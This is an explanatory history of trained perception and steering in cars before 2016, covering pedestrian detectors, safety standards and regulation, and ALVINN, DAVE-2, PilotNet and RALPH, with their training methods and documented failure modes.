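# Trained perception and control in road vehicles before 2016: the first deployments and the safety questions they raised

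## How a trained classifier controls a car, and how cars were approved before

Between 1988 and 2015, software that had learned from examples began to steer and brake cars in ordinary traffic and to recognise what was around them. At the end of the 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh used a small neural network to steer a converted van. Carmakers later fitted production models with cameras that could recognise vehicles and pedestrians. Google ran a fleet of test cars from 2009, and in October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steered customers' cars on motorways. Cars had carried computers for decades, but engineers had written the rules those computers followed. The new software instead got its rules from a training procedure, using examples that engineers supplied. This made safety harder to judge, because the established checks on a car's electronics begin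 with a rule that somebody can read.

### From camera image to brake

*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (Tomè, Monti and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that follows the usual steps. Its input is a video frame of 640 by 480 pixels, stored as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A first program picks out candidate regions, rectangles that might contain a person. The simplest way is to slide a window over the whole frame at several sizes. This misses nobody but passes a huge number of rectangles to the next stage, so Tomè and colleagues used a coarser detector to discard most of them. The system then rescales each remaining rectangle to a fixed size and feeds it to a convolutional neural network, a stack of simple filters whose early layers respond to edges and whose later layers combine edges into more complex shapes.

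The last stage of the stack is a trained classifier, software that assigns an input, such as an image patch, to a category using a rule learned from labelled examples. It outputs a score, and a higher score means the patch is more likely to show a pedestrian. If the score passes a set threshold, the system records a pedestrian at that place in the image.

Before the car can brake or steer, a further program, usually hand-written, has to turn the box in the image into a distance, work out how fast the car is closing on the object and predict whether the two will collide. In automatic emergency braking (AEB), the system brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. The program sends a request to the brake controller, which builds up pressure in the brake lines. In a steering system, an electric motor turns the wheels.

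A detector's speed matters as well as its accuracy. The full detector took 530 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h covers more than seven metres in that time. A lighter version took 46 milliseconds on the same machine, but 405 milliseconds on a small board of the kind then going into prototype cars.

The learned rule consists of the network's weights, the numbers by which each filter multiplies its inputs. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights, which a training program sets using patches that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian". The network scores a patch, and the program compares the score with the label. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times with more patches.

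Tomè and colleagues took a network already trained on 1.2 million general photographs and adapted it with the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset. The dataset contains about ten hours of video from a car in city traffic in good weather, in which annotators had drawn some 350,000 boxes to mark 2,300 different people. The network received five image patches without a pedestrian for every patch with one. They stopped training when the error on recordings the network had not trained on no longer fell.

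The designers of older detectors chose which features of an image patch to compute, such as how strongly and in which directions the brightness changes, and only the final decision was learned from examples. These detectors still count as trained classifiers, since nobody wrote the rule that separates pedestrians from everything else. They were not clearly worse than deep networks at the time. Omran, Hosang and colleagues (2014) compared more than 40 detectors in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* and found that the best deep networks did about as well as the best detectors of the older kinds.

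### The threshold, and inputs unlike the examples

Someone has to choose the threshold, and a choice that reduces one kind of error increases the other. A false positive is a report of an object or hazard that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains 200 pedestrians in total. The figures below are invented, but real detectors behave this way.

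| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Missed (false negatives) | False positives | Miss rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 | 10 | 900 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 176 | 24 | 300 | 12% | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 40 | 100 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 10 | 40% | 0.01 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 lets the classifier detect 30 more pedestrians but adds 800 false detections. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed pedestrians and false detections. Reducing both requires a better classifier or more information, such as a second sensor.

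Researchers therefore compare detectors at a fixed rate of false positives. Tomè and colleagues treated one per ten images as a reasonable rate for a real system. At that rate, a well-known design from 2003 missed 95% of pedestrians, one from 2005 missed 68%, and their own missed just under 20%. The test left out people who were partly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, who are harder to detect. One false positive per ten images is also far too many for a car that brakes for each one.

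A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may still find them in a later one. The average pedestrian in the Caltech videos stays in view for about five seconds, or 150 frames. How much the extra frames help depends on the cause of the miss, since a dark coat against a dark wall will probably be as hard to detect a thirtieth of a second later. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still uses the same basic method, counting detectors' misses at score thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

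All these rates apply only to images from the same source as the training images. An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training examples, and training does not ensure that the classifier will get it right. The classifier still produces a score for it, and that score may be high.

Omran and colleagues measured a mild form of the problem. They trained the same detector on three collections of pictures and tested each version on the Caltech images. The version trained on Caltech's own pictures missed 34.81% of pedestrians, averaged over a range of threshold settings. The miss rate rose to 50.17% with training on INRIA, an older and smaller collection showing people in cities, on beaches and in mountains, and to 61.19% with KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. KITTI's pictures look more like Caltech's than INRIA's do, so visual similarity was a poor guide to how well the training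 would carry over. Omran and colleagues attributed INRIA's advantage to its variety, since the detector learned more from a few diverse pedestrians than from many similar ones. All three collections contained ordinary pictures of people, taken for research on detecting them. A snowy street or a person in a carnival costume may differ much more from the training examples.

### Which part of the car had been trained

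Early automated cars differed in how much of the process from sensing to control was trained, so their successes and crashes differ in what they show about trained software.

In an end-to-end system, one network maps the camera image directly to a steering angle. It learns from pairs of images and steering-wheel positions recorded while a person drives. The Carnegie Mellon van worked this way. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) explained why the approach struggles in traffic. Behind a slow car, some drivers follow and others pass on the left or right, so the training data pairs nearly identical images with conflicting steering angles. A steering angle also gives the network little information to learn from, since it doesn't indicate which part of the image mattered.

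The more common design in industry combined trained perception with hand-written control. Chen and colleagues built a compact version for a driving game. Their network reduced each image to 13 numbers, such as the car's angle to the road and the distances to lane markings and to the cars ahead. A short program did the rest. Its steering rule was

steering command = C × (angle − distance from lane centre ÷ road width),

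where C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. Behind another car, a second formula set the speed from the gap:

v = v_max × (1 − exp(−(c ÷ v_max) × gap − d)),

where v_max is the highest speed allowed and c and d are constants that the engineers calibrate. Anyone can work out from these lines what the car will do for given inputs. Whether the network has measured the gap correctly is another matter: its estimates were reliable up to about 30 metres and grew noisier beyond that.

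This system drove in the game's traffic without a collision. Chen and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network for comparison, which followed an empty track easily but often hit the car ahead in traffic. The comparison was not quite even, because the end-to-end network had learned from about 80,000 traffic images and the first system from 484,815 images. The test was also limited to a game and to speeds of no more than 72 km/h.

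Other famous cars of the period had no trained perception. In 1995 a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich drove to Copenhagen and back, reaching more than 175 km/h on the autobahn. Its programmers had written the vision software by hand, specifying what edges a lane marking makes in an image and where a model of the road predicted those edges would appear. Hand-written vision software makes mistakes too. Chen and colleagues noted that typical lane-finding programs mistook guardrails and cracks in the asphalt for lane markings. But an engineer can trace such a mistake to a line of code and change it.

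The usual terms for how much of the driving a system takes over come from J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International issued in January 2014. The summary in SAE International's *Automated Driving* lists six levels, which describe how the human and the system divide the driving but do not certify that the system does its part well. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, while the human watches the road throughout. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 up the system monitors the road. At Level 3 a human must take over on request, at Level 4 the system can handle the driving even if nobody responds, though only in some conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could. SAE uses "driver assistance" for Level 1 alone, but engineers commonly use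 it for any system that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. Emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. Under the revised text, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a car at any level may have it.

### How carmakers and regulators judged electronics

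The US National Academies visited four large carmakers and a major supplier to learn how they made sure that electronic systems were safe. *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter of the resulting 2012 report, describes broadly similar routines at these companies, though they kept much of the detail secret for commercial reasons.

Work began with thousands of written requirements for a product line, each specific enough to test. Carmakers generally avoided requiring that a part never fail, because no test could confirm it. Engineers then listed how each function might fail, what would follow and how the design would detect or contain the failure. An electronic accelerator pedal, for example, had two independent position sensors. If they disagreed, the car recorded a fault and could cut engine power so that the car moved only slowly. Suppliers tested components against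 dust, salt spray, vibration, heat and radio interference, and carmakers checked the results.

Carmakers tested whole vehicles last. They began on test tracks, where they could repeat a chosen scenario, using artificial targets if necessary. They then drove the vehicles on public roads, with instruments recording how the systems and the drivers behaved. After the vehicles were sold, warranty claims and complaints revealed problems that testing had missed.

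Carmakers acknowledged that testing can cover only a small share of the situations a complex program may meet, so they relied heavily on evidence that the software's supplier had followed a disciplined process. ISO 26262, published in November 2011, set out such a process. It is the international standard for functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers often draw the process as a V. Down the left side, they refine safety goals into detailed requirements and code, and up the right side, they test each layer against the requirement that produced it.

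In the United States, the government did not approve cars before sale. Under the system of self-certification, explained in the National Academies chapter *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Vehicle Safety Programs*, the federal regulator, NHTSA, sets minimum performance standards, and the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets them. The standards leave the design to the manufacturer. The accelerator standard, for example, requires the engine to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, but does not prescribe how. NHTSA began considering an update for electronic throttles in 1995, proposed one in 2002 and withdrew it in 2004. The crash-avoidance standards of the time dealt with such equipment as brakes, tyres, mirrors and wipers, and none covered a camera that recognises pedestrians. A carmaker could therefore sell a car with such a camera without showing the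 classifier to any official.

NHTSA's main power was to order a recall after cars had gone on sale, if it showed that a defect might cause a significant number of failures and posed an unreasonable risk. Nine people screened more than 30,000 complaints a year for signs of defects. In practice, manufacturers recalled cars voluntarily, and NHTSA ordered no passenger-car recalls between 2000 and the report's publication.

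The European Union required type approval under Directive 2007/46/EC. A manufacturer had to submit a prototype to third-party tests on more than 50 topics, let inspectors examine its production arrangements, and give evidence, usually to independent auditors, that it had carried out steps such as failure analysis. Once a member state had approved the type, the manufacturer could sell every car of that type across the Union without further tests on individual cars. Unlike in America, outsiders examined the car before the public drove it, but they too needed a statement of what each part was supposed to do.

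### No written rule for "pedestrian"

Such a statement exists for anti-lock brakes and stability control, which depend on the physics of the car. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, judged the physical models complete enough to show that the design contains no unsafe behaviour. They saw no prospect of showing the same for systems that interpret a traffic scene. Those systems rely on assumptions about what objects are and what people will do next, and some of those assumptions will sometimes be false.

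The process fails in their own example, the safety goal that the car must not perform an unintended emergency stop. To make the goal testable, an engineer has to define "unintended", and one obvious refinement is that the brake must stay off unless the system has detected an obstacle. If the classifier then scores a shadow as a person, the system has detected an obstacle and the brake comes on. Every component has met its written requirement, yet the car has made an unintended emergency stop. ISO 26262 offered little help, since it leaves the nominal performance of electronic systems outside its scope, according to ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*.

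Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, doubted that anyone can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can state partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out some false positives. But defining the whole category seems to require examples, which is why developers turned to training. The examples then serve as a poor substitute for a specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the training set "necessarily incomplete" and says there is no guarantee that it represents the inputs the car will meet. Good performance on those examples is not an independent check, because training adjusted the weights to fit them.

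Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Safely Entering the Deep* that source-code review and tests designed to exercise every part of a program do not carry over to a neural network, because its behaviour is determined by its weights. Salay and colleagues observed that engineers can still write "identify pedestrians" as a top-level requirement, trace it to the hazard, and specify carefully what kinds of images the training and test sets must contain. But engineers cannot write the intermediate requirements that would determine whether the classifier's answer is right for any given patch of pixels.

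## ALVINN: a neural network that steered on real roads, 1988–1995

Carnegie Mellon's Navlab van used a neural network to follow roads, with no written rule defining a road. The van was a converted Chevrolet with a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers, and a person could still drive it normally. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at the university, developed the network and named the system ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of the work, and the system was first intended for unmanned military vehicles. ALVINN was an end-to-end system, meaning that the network turned sensor input directly into steering commands, which a conventional controller carried out.

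### A network trained on drawn roads

Pomerleau presented the first version in *ALVINN*, a 1988 conference paper. The network had 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 came from a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. Each gave the brightness of one patch in blue light, where road and surroundings contrasted most. Another 256 came from the range finder, and the last indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. All the inputs fed 29 hidden units, each of which summed its weighted inputs and passed on a single value.

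The hidden units fed 46 outputs. One supplied the light-or-dark number for the next image, and the other 45 stood for steering directions, ordered from sharp left to sharp right. The correct direction was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. Pomerleau trained the network with target values of 1.00 for the correct direction, then 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 on either side, and zero everywhere else. These values reflected the fact that neighbouring directions are nearly as good as the correct one. On the road, the van took the direction with the highest output.

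Collecting enough photographs of real roads seemed impractical, so Pomerleau wrote a program to generate artificial road images, varying factors such as the road's position, the lighting and the image noise. The network trained on 1,200 of these images, 40 times each. On new artificial images, it came within two steps of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

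A hand-programmed vision system from another group at the university had recently driven the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, on a faster computer. Pomerleau's argument for the network was that it took much less time to develop. Training took half an hour, whereas the university's vision researchers had needed many months of programming and tuning to get similar results. That half hour excludes the time spent writing the program that drew the roads, and the roughly six hours of computing needed to draw the 1,200 images. The drawing program soon became an obstacle, because the network steered badly when the real road had sharper bends than the drawn ones, and a motorway with several lanes would have needed a far more elaborate program.

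The network was larger than necessary. When Pomerleau replaced the range finder's image with a constant one showing no obstacles, the driving got no worse. The later standard version took a 30-by-32 image from one sensor and had four hidden units, 30 steering outputs and about 4,000 weights. Networks with more hidden units took longer to train and drove no better.

### Four minutes behind a human driver

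Training on a person's driving replaced training on drawn roads. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), calls this method training on the fly. Someone drove the van along the kind of road it was to handle while the camera took pictures. The driver's steering direction at that moment served as the label for each picture, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

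Simply copying a competent driver fails, though, because such a driver keeps to the middle of the road. The training pictures then include no view from a van that has drifted towards the verge, and no example of how to get back. Once the network is steering, its small errors carry the van into these unfamiliar positions. Pomerleau had foreseen this problem in the 1988 paper. Asking the driver to swerve on purpose would have supplied the missing views, but someone would have had to switch the learning off for each swerve and on again for the return. Swerving would also have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

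Pomerleau generated the missing views in software instead. The camera's height and angle were known, so a program that assumed flat ground could estimate what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different position. It made 14 altered copies of each real picture, as if the van stood up to 0.6 metres to the left or right and pointed up to 6 degrees off course.

Each copy also needed a new label, because the driver's steering direction was right only for the driver's position. The program found the point that the van would have reached on the driver's course in two to three seconds, and calculated the arc that led to the same point from the altered position:

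r = (l² + d²) ÷ 2d,

where r is the radius of the arc, l is the distance to look ahead, and d is how far from the target the van would end up if it drove straight on for that distance. With a look-ahead of 20 metres, a van that would miss the target by one metre gets an arc with a radius of about 200 metres. If it would miss by two metres, the radius is about 100 metres, a turn twice as sharp. People steer in much the same way. In an earlier study at 50 km/h, drivers who found themselves a metre off course responded with arcs of 511 to 1,194 metres' radius, and the formula gives 594.

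The other difficulty was that the weights changed continually during the drive, so a long straight stretch at the end could wipe out what the network had learned on earlier bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 pictures and trained on all of them in every cycle. Fifteen new pictures, the real one and its 14 copies, replaced 15 old ones each time. Discarding the oldest let the buffer fill up with right turns during a long right-hand bend. If the pictures on which the network did best were discarded instead, the driver's lapses of attention stayed in the buffer, because the network never learned to reproduce them. Pomerleau settled on discarding whichever picture's removal would bring the average steering direction in the buffer closest to straight ahead.

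A training cycle took 2.5 seconds, and the network needed about 100 of them, or roughly four minutes of driving. Engineers still wrote rules governing what ALVINN trained on. These rules included a good deal of hand-written knowledge, such as the geometry of the camera, a model of how people steer, and the assumption that left and right turns balance out in the long run.

### How closely it kept to the road

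Pomerleau trained three networks to test whether the altered copies and the buffer helped. All three trained on the same number of pictures, from 150 metres of a narrow paved path that ended in a long right turn. Each then drove a different 100-metre stretch at 4 mph (6 km/h).

The network trained only on the camera's original pictures soon ran off the right side of the path because the final bend had biased it towards turning right. The second network, trained with the altered copies but no buffer, stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The third, trained with both the copies and the buffer, averaged 2.7 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm.

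To get these figures, Pomerleau marked the centre of the path by hand every metre, in paint too faint to affect the camera image. He ran a thin tube from a bucket of water to the middle of the van's rear axle, so that the van dripped a trail as it drove. Before the water dried, he measured the trail's distance from the marks.

The same method allowed a comparison with the human trainer. Over three runs of a 140-metre stretch at 5 mph, with fewer fallen leaves on the path than in the first test, the network was on average 6.9 cm from the centre and the trainer 5.7 cm. ALVINN closely matched a person on this path at low speed. An average over a few hundred metres cannot show how often a system makes rare, large errors, which is what matters for safety.

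Pomerleau tested the network both by letting it drive and by comparing its output with a person's steering on recorded pictures. The comparison was easier but less informative, because it treated the person as always right. It also covered only the positions that a careful driver gets into, so a network that could not recover from a mistake might still score well.

### From a campus path to the motorway

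Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported that ALVINN could drive for up to half a mile at 20 mph (32 km/h), the van's top speed. By his 1992 thesis, ALVINN had a faster vehicle and had reached 55 mph (89 km/h). Its longest run was 21.2 miles (34 km) at an average of 45 mph, on an old motorway open to other traffic, where fourteen cars overtook it. Pomerleau counted this as a world record for autonomous driving. The previous record was 12 miles, set by Ernst Dickmanns's group on a new stretch of autobahn closed to other vehicles. Pomerleau's *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* (1994) reported that ALVINN had driven army vehicles at speeds of up to 70 mph (113 km/h) and for distances of over 90 miles (145 km) without human intervention.

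ALVINN also followed dirt tracks marked only by two wheel ruts, where programs that searched for a road-coloured strip failed. With the camera facing backwards, it reversed along the campus path at 10 mph, faster than the 7 mph its trainer could manage. With a laser sensor in place of the camera, it drove in complete darkness.

These achievements depended on human restrictions. On the motorway the van kept to the left lane, away from the confusing exits on the right. Pomerleau also limited the network's turns to a radius of at least 100 metres, partly so that an error could not send the van into the next lane. A safety driver, trained to take over when the automation erred, sat at the wheel throughout and ended the 21.2-mile run when the road's width changed and the network could no longer steer properly. ALVINN only steered towards where the road seemed to go. It did not read signs or traffic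 lights, and at a fork the first version could swing back and forth between the two branches.

### Learned cues that failed on the road

In training, any image feature that correlates with the correct steering direction is useful to the network, even if it has nothing to do with the road. ALVINN was small enough that Pomerleau could display its weights as pictures and see which parts of the image it relied on. These pictures explained several failures.

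One problem came from the altered copies of the camera images. Shifting an image to make the van appear a metre further right left an empty strip along the right-hand edge, because the camera had not recorded that ground. The first version of the software filled each empty pixel from the nearest known point on the ground, which smeared features sideways. A painted line that ran into the edge of the original image continued across the strip as a horizontal streak.

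The length of the streak and the steering label both depended on how far the software had shifted the picture. The network could therefore get much of the correct steering from the streak and rely less on the road. Real camera images have no streaks, so the network steered poorly when it drove by itself. Pomerleau changed the software to extend features along the direction of travel, as real lane markings run. He then trained two networks on the same drive, one with each version, and tested them on 100 new, unaltered pictures. The change cut the average error by 37%, from 3.5 steps on the steering scale to 2.2. Testing the network on more of the altered pictures would not have revealed the problem, because they all contained the streak.

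The second failure occurred with working software, after Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network learned without difficulty and drove well in that direction, but when the van went back the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau explained in the 1990 paper that the network had developed only weak detectors for the road itself, since the dirt hardly differed from the ground beside it, and had relied on the position of the ditch. On the way back, the ditch was on the left, and the weak detectors were just enough to keep the van on the road. The ditch had been a good guide to steering during training, and nothing in the pictures showed that it was specific to that route.

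A similar mistake ended a motorway run. During the two miles of training, grass along the left side of the road appeared as a dark triangle in the upper corner of the image, and the triangle's size was a good indication of the van's position in its lane. On images where a guardrail replaced the grass, the network's steering error more than doubled. In one test, the network drove four miles before reaching a bridge with concrete barriers in place of the grass, where it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

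Pomerleau first tried a standard remedy, adding random noise to every pixel during training, but this made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then succeeded by imitating disturbances that really occur. Three out of four times that a picture was presented, the software recoloured an existing patch or painted in a new one, usually towards the upper corners, where a barrier or an overtaking car might appear. A network trained this way made hardly more errors on the guardrail pictures than on the others. It also crossed the bridge and then made the 21.2-mile run.

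Pomerleau argued that training for longer might not help. Over many miles of motorway the grass is a reliable cue and bridges are rare, so a network can lower its total error by using the grass and accepting large errors at the few bridges. In driving, avoiding those large errors matters more than lowering the total. The painted patches overcame this problem, but only because Pomerleau had seen the failure, understood it and could describe what barriers and passing cars do to an image. The method left out cars directly ahead, as he acknowledged, and offered no protection against disturbances that nobody had thought of.

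### Estimating when the network could not be trusted

Even well-trained networks worked only on roads like those in their training. A network trained on the bare campus path could not follow it under snow, because the path was then darker than its surroundings instead of lighter. Pomerleau preferred to train a separate network for each kind of road, and each network took only minutes to train. But the van then needed a way to tell which network, if any, suited the road ahead.

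The shape of the steering output gave some indication of whether the network's steering was reliable. On a familiar road, the output was close to the ideal, a hill with a single peak, while at a fork it might have two peaks. But Pomerleau found an image on which this check failed. He trained a network on drawings of a two-lane road with unbroken lines, then gave it one with a large piece of the right-hand line missing. The output was slightly closer to the ideal hill than for a normal drawing.

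In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau proposed checking whether the image itself resembles those used in training. The network has 960 extra outputs, one for each input pixel, and learns to reproduce the image as well as to steer. The information for the copy must pass through a few hidden units, which cannot carry 960 separate numbers, so they come to encode what the training images have in common, chiefly the positions of road edges and lane markings. The network therefore reproduces familiar images nearly intact but badly distorts unfamiliar ones. In the drawing with the missing piece of line, for instance, it filled in the gap.

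The measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient between the camera image I and the reconstruction R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I×R − mean of I × mean of R) ÷ (σ_I × σ_R).

The mean of I×R is the average product of corresponding pixels, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values in each image. A perfect copy gives ρ = 1, and two unrelated images give a value near 0. Pomerleau used 1 − ρ as the reconstruction error. He preferred this to summing pixel differences because it ignores overall changes in brightness and contrast, which occur on familiar roads too.

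The test used a quarter of a mile of road that began as a single lane, passed a junction and became a two-lane street. The network had trained on single-lane road. At each point Pomerleau compared the reconstruction error with the steering error, the difference between the network's steering curve and a person's. The two errors rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92.

The result is strong, but the test was small. The road had one big change, from one lane to two, so a measure that did little more than separate the two halves could have produced a high correlation. The simpler check on the shape of the output did almost as well with the same network, at 0.90. Pomerleau suggested that combining the two might work best, since the output check tends to miss problems when the output looks sound on a strange image, while the reconstruction check tends to raise false alarms over strange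 features that are irrelevant to steering. An earlier version of the reconstruction method raised such a false alarm at a left-hand bend that was sharper than most in the training set, though the network steered it correctly.

The van used the estimate to set its speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. If the map showed a junction ahead, a sudden rise in the reconstruction error confirmed that the van had reached it. The system could also run several networks at once and follow whichever reconstructed the current image best. The van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph this way, switching networks automatically. Because each network's score was independent of the others, the system could also recognise when none of them fitted.

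Pomerleau recognised that the method had limits. It works because the network has few hidden units and narrow training, and a network large enough to copy any image would give no warning. Making the hidden units reproduce the whole image might also leave less capacity for steering, although Pomerleau did not observe this. A more basic limitation is that the formula measures whether an image resembles the training images and includes nothing about steering, so it can miss cases where the network has learned the wrong response to a familiar scene. Someone also has to decide how large an error should make the van slow down or hand over control. As with a pedestrian detector, that threshold involves a trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. The paper reports a correlation but no rate for either kind of mistake.

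### Learned steering after ALVINN

Pomerleau used a different system, RALPH, for the cross-country drive of 1995. End-to-end steering continued as research on small robots. In DAVE, a six-month DARPA project that began in 2003, a neural network steered a half-metre model car through cluttered yards, and the car went about 20 metres between crashes. Some of the project's engineers later joined the chip maker NVIDIA to try the idea on full-sized cars.

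*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described DAVE-2 and named ALVINN as its inspiration. Like ALVINN, DAVE-2 learned end to end from a human driver's steering. Its network was convolutional, with about 250,000 weights, and was trained on selected parts of some 72 hours of driving in many kinds of weather. It also had to learn to recover after drifting off course, and, as with ALVINN, its training included shifted views of the road for this purpose. Two extra cameras, one on each side, supplied off-centre views, and software generated further shifts and rotations, assuming flat ground. Each altered image was labelled with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

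On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns into other roads. It also covered ten miles of motorway without an intervention. For tests in simulation, Bojarski and colleagues defined the percentage as

autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed time in seconds) × 100,

on the assumption that a person needs six seconds to take over, re-centre the car and hand control back. If interventions on the road took equally long, 98% would mean one every five minutes.

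NVIDIA continued the work under the name PilotNet. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen et al., 2020) reports that by mid-2020 the system could steer for about 500 km on average before a person had to take over, up from about 10 km in early versions. This average is for motorway driving with one camera and no map, excluding places where motorways split or merge. By then PilotNet produced a path for a separate controller to follow instead of a steering angle, because the same angle takes different cars along different paths and is hard to combine with the output of an obstacle detector.

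The old failures also recurred. Before a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the engineers trained the network on the course during rainy weather. The car drove worse in sunshine, and it failed to keep to its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. More training on the spot fixed both problems.

In 2019 a problem like the smeared edge appeared in NVIDIA's networks, and this time it affected testing as well as training. NVIDIA tested the networks in a simulator that replayed real video. Whenever the simulated car left the human driver's path, the software shifted the image to match, using the same flat-ground method used to make the training images. This bent lampposts and other upright objects and left traces too fine for people to see. The network learned to steer to reduce these distortions, which led it back to the human driver's path. Its simulator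 scores kept improving while the real car became less stable.

The engineers got a clue to the fault when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator. Those simulations used recordings, included by accident, of a human driver changing lanes. Bojarski and colleagues then devised a test for the fault. A person drove the same motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network drove in simulations made from each recording. A network without the fault should keep to the same position in both. If the person was a metre off centre each time and the network followed by half a metre, it scored 50%. Networks trained to follow the human driver's path often scored above 50%. When people marked the lane edges in the training videos and the networks were trained to follow the centre line between them, scores fell below 5% and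 the cars drove well on real roads.

The test worked because it varied the driver's position separately from the road, which neither the training data nor the simulator had done. The altered images had contained traces of how far the software had moved them, like the streaks in ALVINN's pictures, and the network could determine the correct steering from these traces alone. More data had not removed the problem, which appeared while NVIDIA was enlarging the training set and adjusting the network for higher simulator scores.

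Large end-to-end networks have since reached customers. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which still required driver supervision. A network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. In June 2025 the company began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars running a version of this software, with an employee in the front passenger seat to intervene. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 1, a model that turns camera video into a path for the car and a written explanation of its choice. It has about 10 billion weights, roughly 2.5 million times as many as ALVINN.

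## The 1995 cross-country drive and the federal tests

ALVINN needed a few minutes of retraining for each new kind of road. That was fast for a neural network, but the network could not steer during retraining, and a van at 55 mph (89 km/h) covers almost two miles in two minutes. In *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent filed in July 1995, Pomerleau gave this delay as a reason for building a successor, since paving, markings and light change often on a real journey. The successor, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), contained no neural network.

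ALVINN was also unsuited to warning drivers who were drifting off the road, a task Carnegie Mellon had been working on under contract to NHTSA since 1993. ALVINN learned by copying the driver, so a drowsy driver would have taught it to drift. NHTSA's *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1995) described both problems and reported only limited success with a library of ready-trained networks.

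Todd Jochem, who had been a doctoral student on the project, recalled in Crowe and Jochem's *Back to the Future* (2015) that Pomerleau had the idea for RALPH on a drive down the Rocky Mountains in a snowstorm. Pomerleau dropped ALVINN at once, and by April or May 1995 RALPH drove as well as ALVINN on local roads.

### Straightening the road

RALPH relied on a fact that Pomerleau could write down: lane markings, road edges, ruts and oil stains all run parallel to the road. *RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) divided steering into three steps: sampling the image, finding the road's curvature and finding the van's position in the lane.

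The program first cropped the camera image to a strip of ground seven metres wide, from about 20 to 70 metres ahead. It then averaged the pixels into a grid of 32 columns and 30 rows. Every row covered the same seven-metre width, so markings that converged towards the horizon in the original image now ran parallel.

To find the curvature, the program tried several guesses (nine in the version Pomerleau patented) and tested how well each one straightened the picture. At a distance d ahead, a road with a radius of r has bent sideways by roughly

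shift = d² ÷ 2r.

For a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the sideways shift is 0.2 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 2.45 metres at 70 metres, or about one column at the bottom of the grid and eleven at the top. The program slid each row back by the amount the guessed curve implied, then added up the brightness in each column. A correct guess put the pale markings and dark asphalt into separate columns, so the totals differed sharply between neighbouring columns, while a wrong guess spread the markings over several columns. The program scored each guess by adding up these differences and kept the one with the highest score.

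This left a profile of 32 column totals. RALPH compared it with a template profile recorded when the van was in the middle of the lane, sliding one along the other until they matched best. The size of this shift gave the van's offset from the lane centre. The program then combined curvature and offset into a steering command.

Only the 32 numbers in the template had to change for a new road. The driver could centre the van and press a button, which produced a new template in under a tenth of a second. The program could also pick one from a stored library, or blend a little of the current profile into the template to follow gradual changes such as the movement of the sun. For sudden changes, it continually built a second template from the road 70 to 100 metres ahead. When the van reached that stretch and the old template no longer matched, the program switched to the new one. This took about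 two seconds and needed no action by the driver.

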